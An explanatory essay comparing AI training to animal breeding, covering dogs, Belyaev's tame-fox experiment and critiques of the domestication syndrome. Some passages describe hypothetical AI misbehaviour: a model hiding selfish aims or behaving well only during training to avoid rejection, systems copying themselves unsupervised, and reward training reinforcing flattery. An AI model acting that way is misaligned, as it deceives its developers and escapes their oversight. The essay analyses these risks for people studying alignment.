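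People can also behave in entirely new ways without changing their desires. Curiosity and the fear of death once led people to find out which plants were safe to eat, and much later helped lead them to eradicate smallpox. Likewise, a model with new abilities or opportunities could do things its developers never saw, while keeping every drive it acquired in training.

### Dogs and the choice of reward

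Developers choose both the reward and the situations in which a model can earn it, so training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Dogs are a more encouraging example than humans. People bred dogs largely for how they behaved around people, and many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use dogs to answer Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. They agree that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. But dog breeding meets the same conditions, and breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience. People often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding.

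Boudry and Friederich judge domestication mainly by who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to build, copy and release. They would become feral if they copied themselves without supervision, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition between feral systems could be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. Some breeders have produced aggressive dogs on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI.

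People who choose the reward may still fail to measure the trait they want. Dairy breeders chose which bulls to use, yet they reduced their cows' fertility for decades because they selected mainly for milk. OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up ratings, which are an imperfect measure of helpfulness. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on this problem: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Dog owners had an advantage because they lived with their dogs for years and saw how the dogs treated children, strangers and livestock.

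Dogs also couldn't work out what breeders were selecting for. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that can work this out and hides its selfishness to avoid rejection. They argue that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain how selfishness arose. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers noticing and responding.

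That is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on selfishness building up over generations. Any aim that differs from the rewarded one could give a capable model a reason to behave well during training. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out other catastrophic kinds of deception. The example of dogs also doesn't show what a friendly disposition would lead to in a far more intelligent animal. Such an animal might prefer a world full of ideal owners to the world that people want.

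### Belyaev's foxes

The history of dogs can't show what selection for friendliness does by itself, because people also fed dogs, worked them and bred them for their looks. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) describes how the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to study domestication in real time in 1959. He tested how 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms reacted to a hand in their cage, and bred the next generation from the least fearful. For comparison, the researchers used unselected foxes that also lived on farms.

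*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only about 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation, which corresponds to selection intensities of 2.06 and 1.40. Each parent supplies half the genes, so the overall intensity is the average of the two, 1.73, which is almost the same as breeding the top 10% of both sexes.

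Within about ten generations, Belyaev had foxes that sought human attention. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that white spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within six generations, although nobody had selected for them. Darwin had noticed similar traits in many domestic animals, and biologists now call the combination the domestication syndrome. Belyaev proposed that selection for tameness had altered bodily systems that also affect other traits. If so, the changes were what breeders call correlated responses.

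Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, collected the published frequencies.

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Already present on Canadian fur farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spots | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

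Most tame foxes had neither white spots nor a curled tail. The difference in ears is so small that it would be statistically significant only with more than 42,000 foxes in each group, even if every fox counted as an independent observation. Lord and colleagues found no reported significance tests for any of these differences.

### Traits older than the experiment

The last column of the table comes from the foxes' history. Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton started a fox farm on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, in 1887. Breeders there selected for unusual coats, including white spots, and experts of the time linked docility to better reproduction. A 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding a calm fox. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs of foxes to start a Russian fur industry. A genetic study of 24 foxes from Belyaev's experiment traced all of their maternal ancestry to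 Canada.

Belyaev began with foxes from fur farms, although many retellings say they were wild. He described their origin correctly, but he also called the unselected animals "wild controls". Anyone who compared his tame foxes with truly wild ones would credit ten generations of selection with changes that Canadian farmers had begun decades earlier.

Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start and later ran it, disputes this criticism. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports her view that fewer than 10% of the fur-farm foxes showed neither strong fear nor strong aggression. If she is right, selection still made a rare disposition common.

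Lord and colleagues set three conditions for a trait to count as a side effect of selection for tameness. It must appear or quickly become more common once selection begins, it must be significantly more common in the selected population, and tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. No trait in the fox experiment met all three.

The foxes' earlier history alone doesn't rule out a correlated response. Selection can act only on traits that vary, so one would expect some foxes to have had white spots before selection began. If both groups started with spots on 1% of foxes and only the tame group reached 12%, the increase would still need explaining.

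One possible explanation is chance, because both populations were small. In a population equivalent to N randomly breeding animals, the chance change in a variant's frequency p over t generations has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ])

Suppose that only foxes with two copies of a variant have white spots. If the share of foxes with spots rises from 1% to 12%, the variant's frequency has risen from 10% to about 35%. If 30 males and 100 females breed in each generation, the effective population size is 4 × 30 × 100/130, or about 92. The difference in the variant's frequency that arises by chance between two such populations has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points after ten generations and 19 after 40. Chance is therefore unlikely to produce a 25-point gap in ten generations, but could easily do so in 40. The researchers periodically brought in foxes from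 other farms to limit these chance changes, so the real standard deviations were probably smaller.

Breeding several separate lines of tame foxes would have shown more clearly whether selection for tameness caused the spots. Nielsen and Andersen's mouse experiment had three lines for each kind of selection, and a side effect that appeared in all three would be unlikely to be chance. Another check is whether tamer animals are more likely to have spots. Lord and colleagues found no such data for the foxes, but genetic mapping in rats selected for tameness showed that white spotting and reduced fear were not inherited together.

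The evidence for effects on stress and reproduction is better. *Being a Dog* reports much lower cortisol, a stress hormone, in the tame foxes. Lord and colleagues say the tame foxes' longer breeding season may result directly from their reduced fear, since stress suppresses reproduction in captivity. An early study of the same foxes found that less fearful animals bred earlier, and that those that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a similar experiment with wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness changed behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry.

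### The replies and the missing baseline

In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues agree that Lord and colleagues raised valid points about the foxes' origins. But they consider the three conditions too restrictive, because these exclude features that most domestic animals share. They would define the syndrome by the traits themselves, such as changes in behaviour, colour, body size and brain size. Zeder (2020) also criticised the evaluation in *Straw Foxes*, and Trut and colleagues published their own letter.

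Wright's definition suits descriptions of domestic animals, but it leaves open whether selection for tameness caused the traits they share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson add in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the comparisons use the wrong wild animals. Researchers compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses, and alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Nobody had established how much two equally separate populations would differ without domestication.

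Domestic animals differ from wild ones in food, housing and reproduction as well as tameness, and any of these could cause their other traits. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes changes in reproduction as the cause. Belyaev also kept a control line of unselected foxes in captivity, so captivity alone can't explain the differences between them and his selected foxes.

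Developers need the same comparisons to identify the side effects of a reward. Suppose a model admits uncertainty in 4% of its answers before training with a reward for politeness and 12% after. A copy given the same amount of training without that reward, like the baseline in OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, might reach 10%. Then only two of the eight percentage points gained can be due to the reward. If repeated runs of the same training typically differ by three points, even that two-point difference may be due to chance.

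Lord and colleagues also point out that Belyaev's team knew which traits they hoped to find and could see them while judging the foxes' behaviour. This may have unconsciously influenced their judgements. A developer can avoid this problem more easily by hiding from the judges which model wrote each answer.

### From breeding to gradient training

A trait's variation and its covariance with the score matter in both breeding and gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps. The table lists the main differences between the two.

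| | Animal breeding | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and new combinations of existing genes | Answers sampled from the model, and examples that developers add |
| Inheritance | Half of each parent's genes, and nothing the parents learned | All the weights, including what earlier training taught the model |
| Time for one step | A generation, often years | One update, often seconds or minutes |
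| Precision | Breeders keep or reject whole animals | The program calculates an adjustment for every weight |

Breeders must wait for a useful mutation, whereas developers can write examples of the behaviour they want. Min and colleagues needed only 405 sentence pairs to teach BERT to notice swapped nouns. However, breeders have the advantage that reproduction can separate useful genes from harmful ones, such as Chief's mutation. A network has no natural process that separates its traits, although a developer can go back to a copy saved before the problem appeared.

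Gradient training is much more precise than breeding. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 small, independent effects of equal size. The best of 100 animals will on average score 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, but only 2.51/√10,000, or about 0.025, on each effect. A gradient estimates which way to change all 10,000 at once. Learning in the brain seems closer to gradient training than to breeding, since it also makes many small adjustments to one network. But people can't choose what their brains find rewarding in the way that developers can choose a model's reward.

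Greater precision raises the score faster, whether or not the score measures what the developer wants. Reward training is also less precise than the table suggests. In GRPO, when the program gives one reward to a whole answer, the update makes everything in that answer more probable. A correct result at the end therefore also reinforces a flattering first sentence, so training can increase flattery if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.
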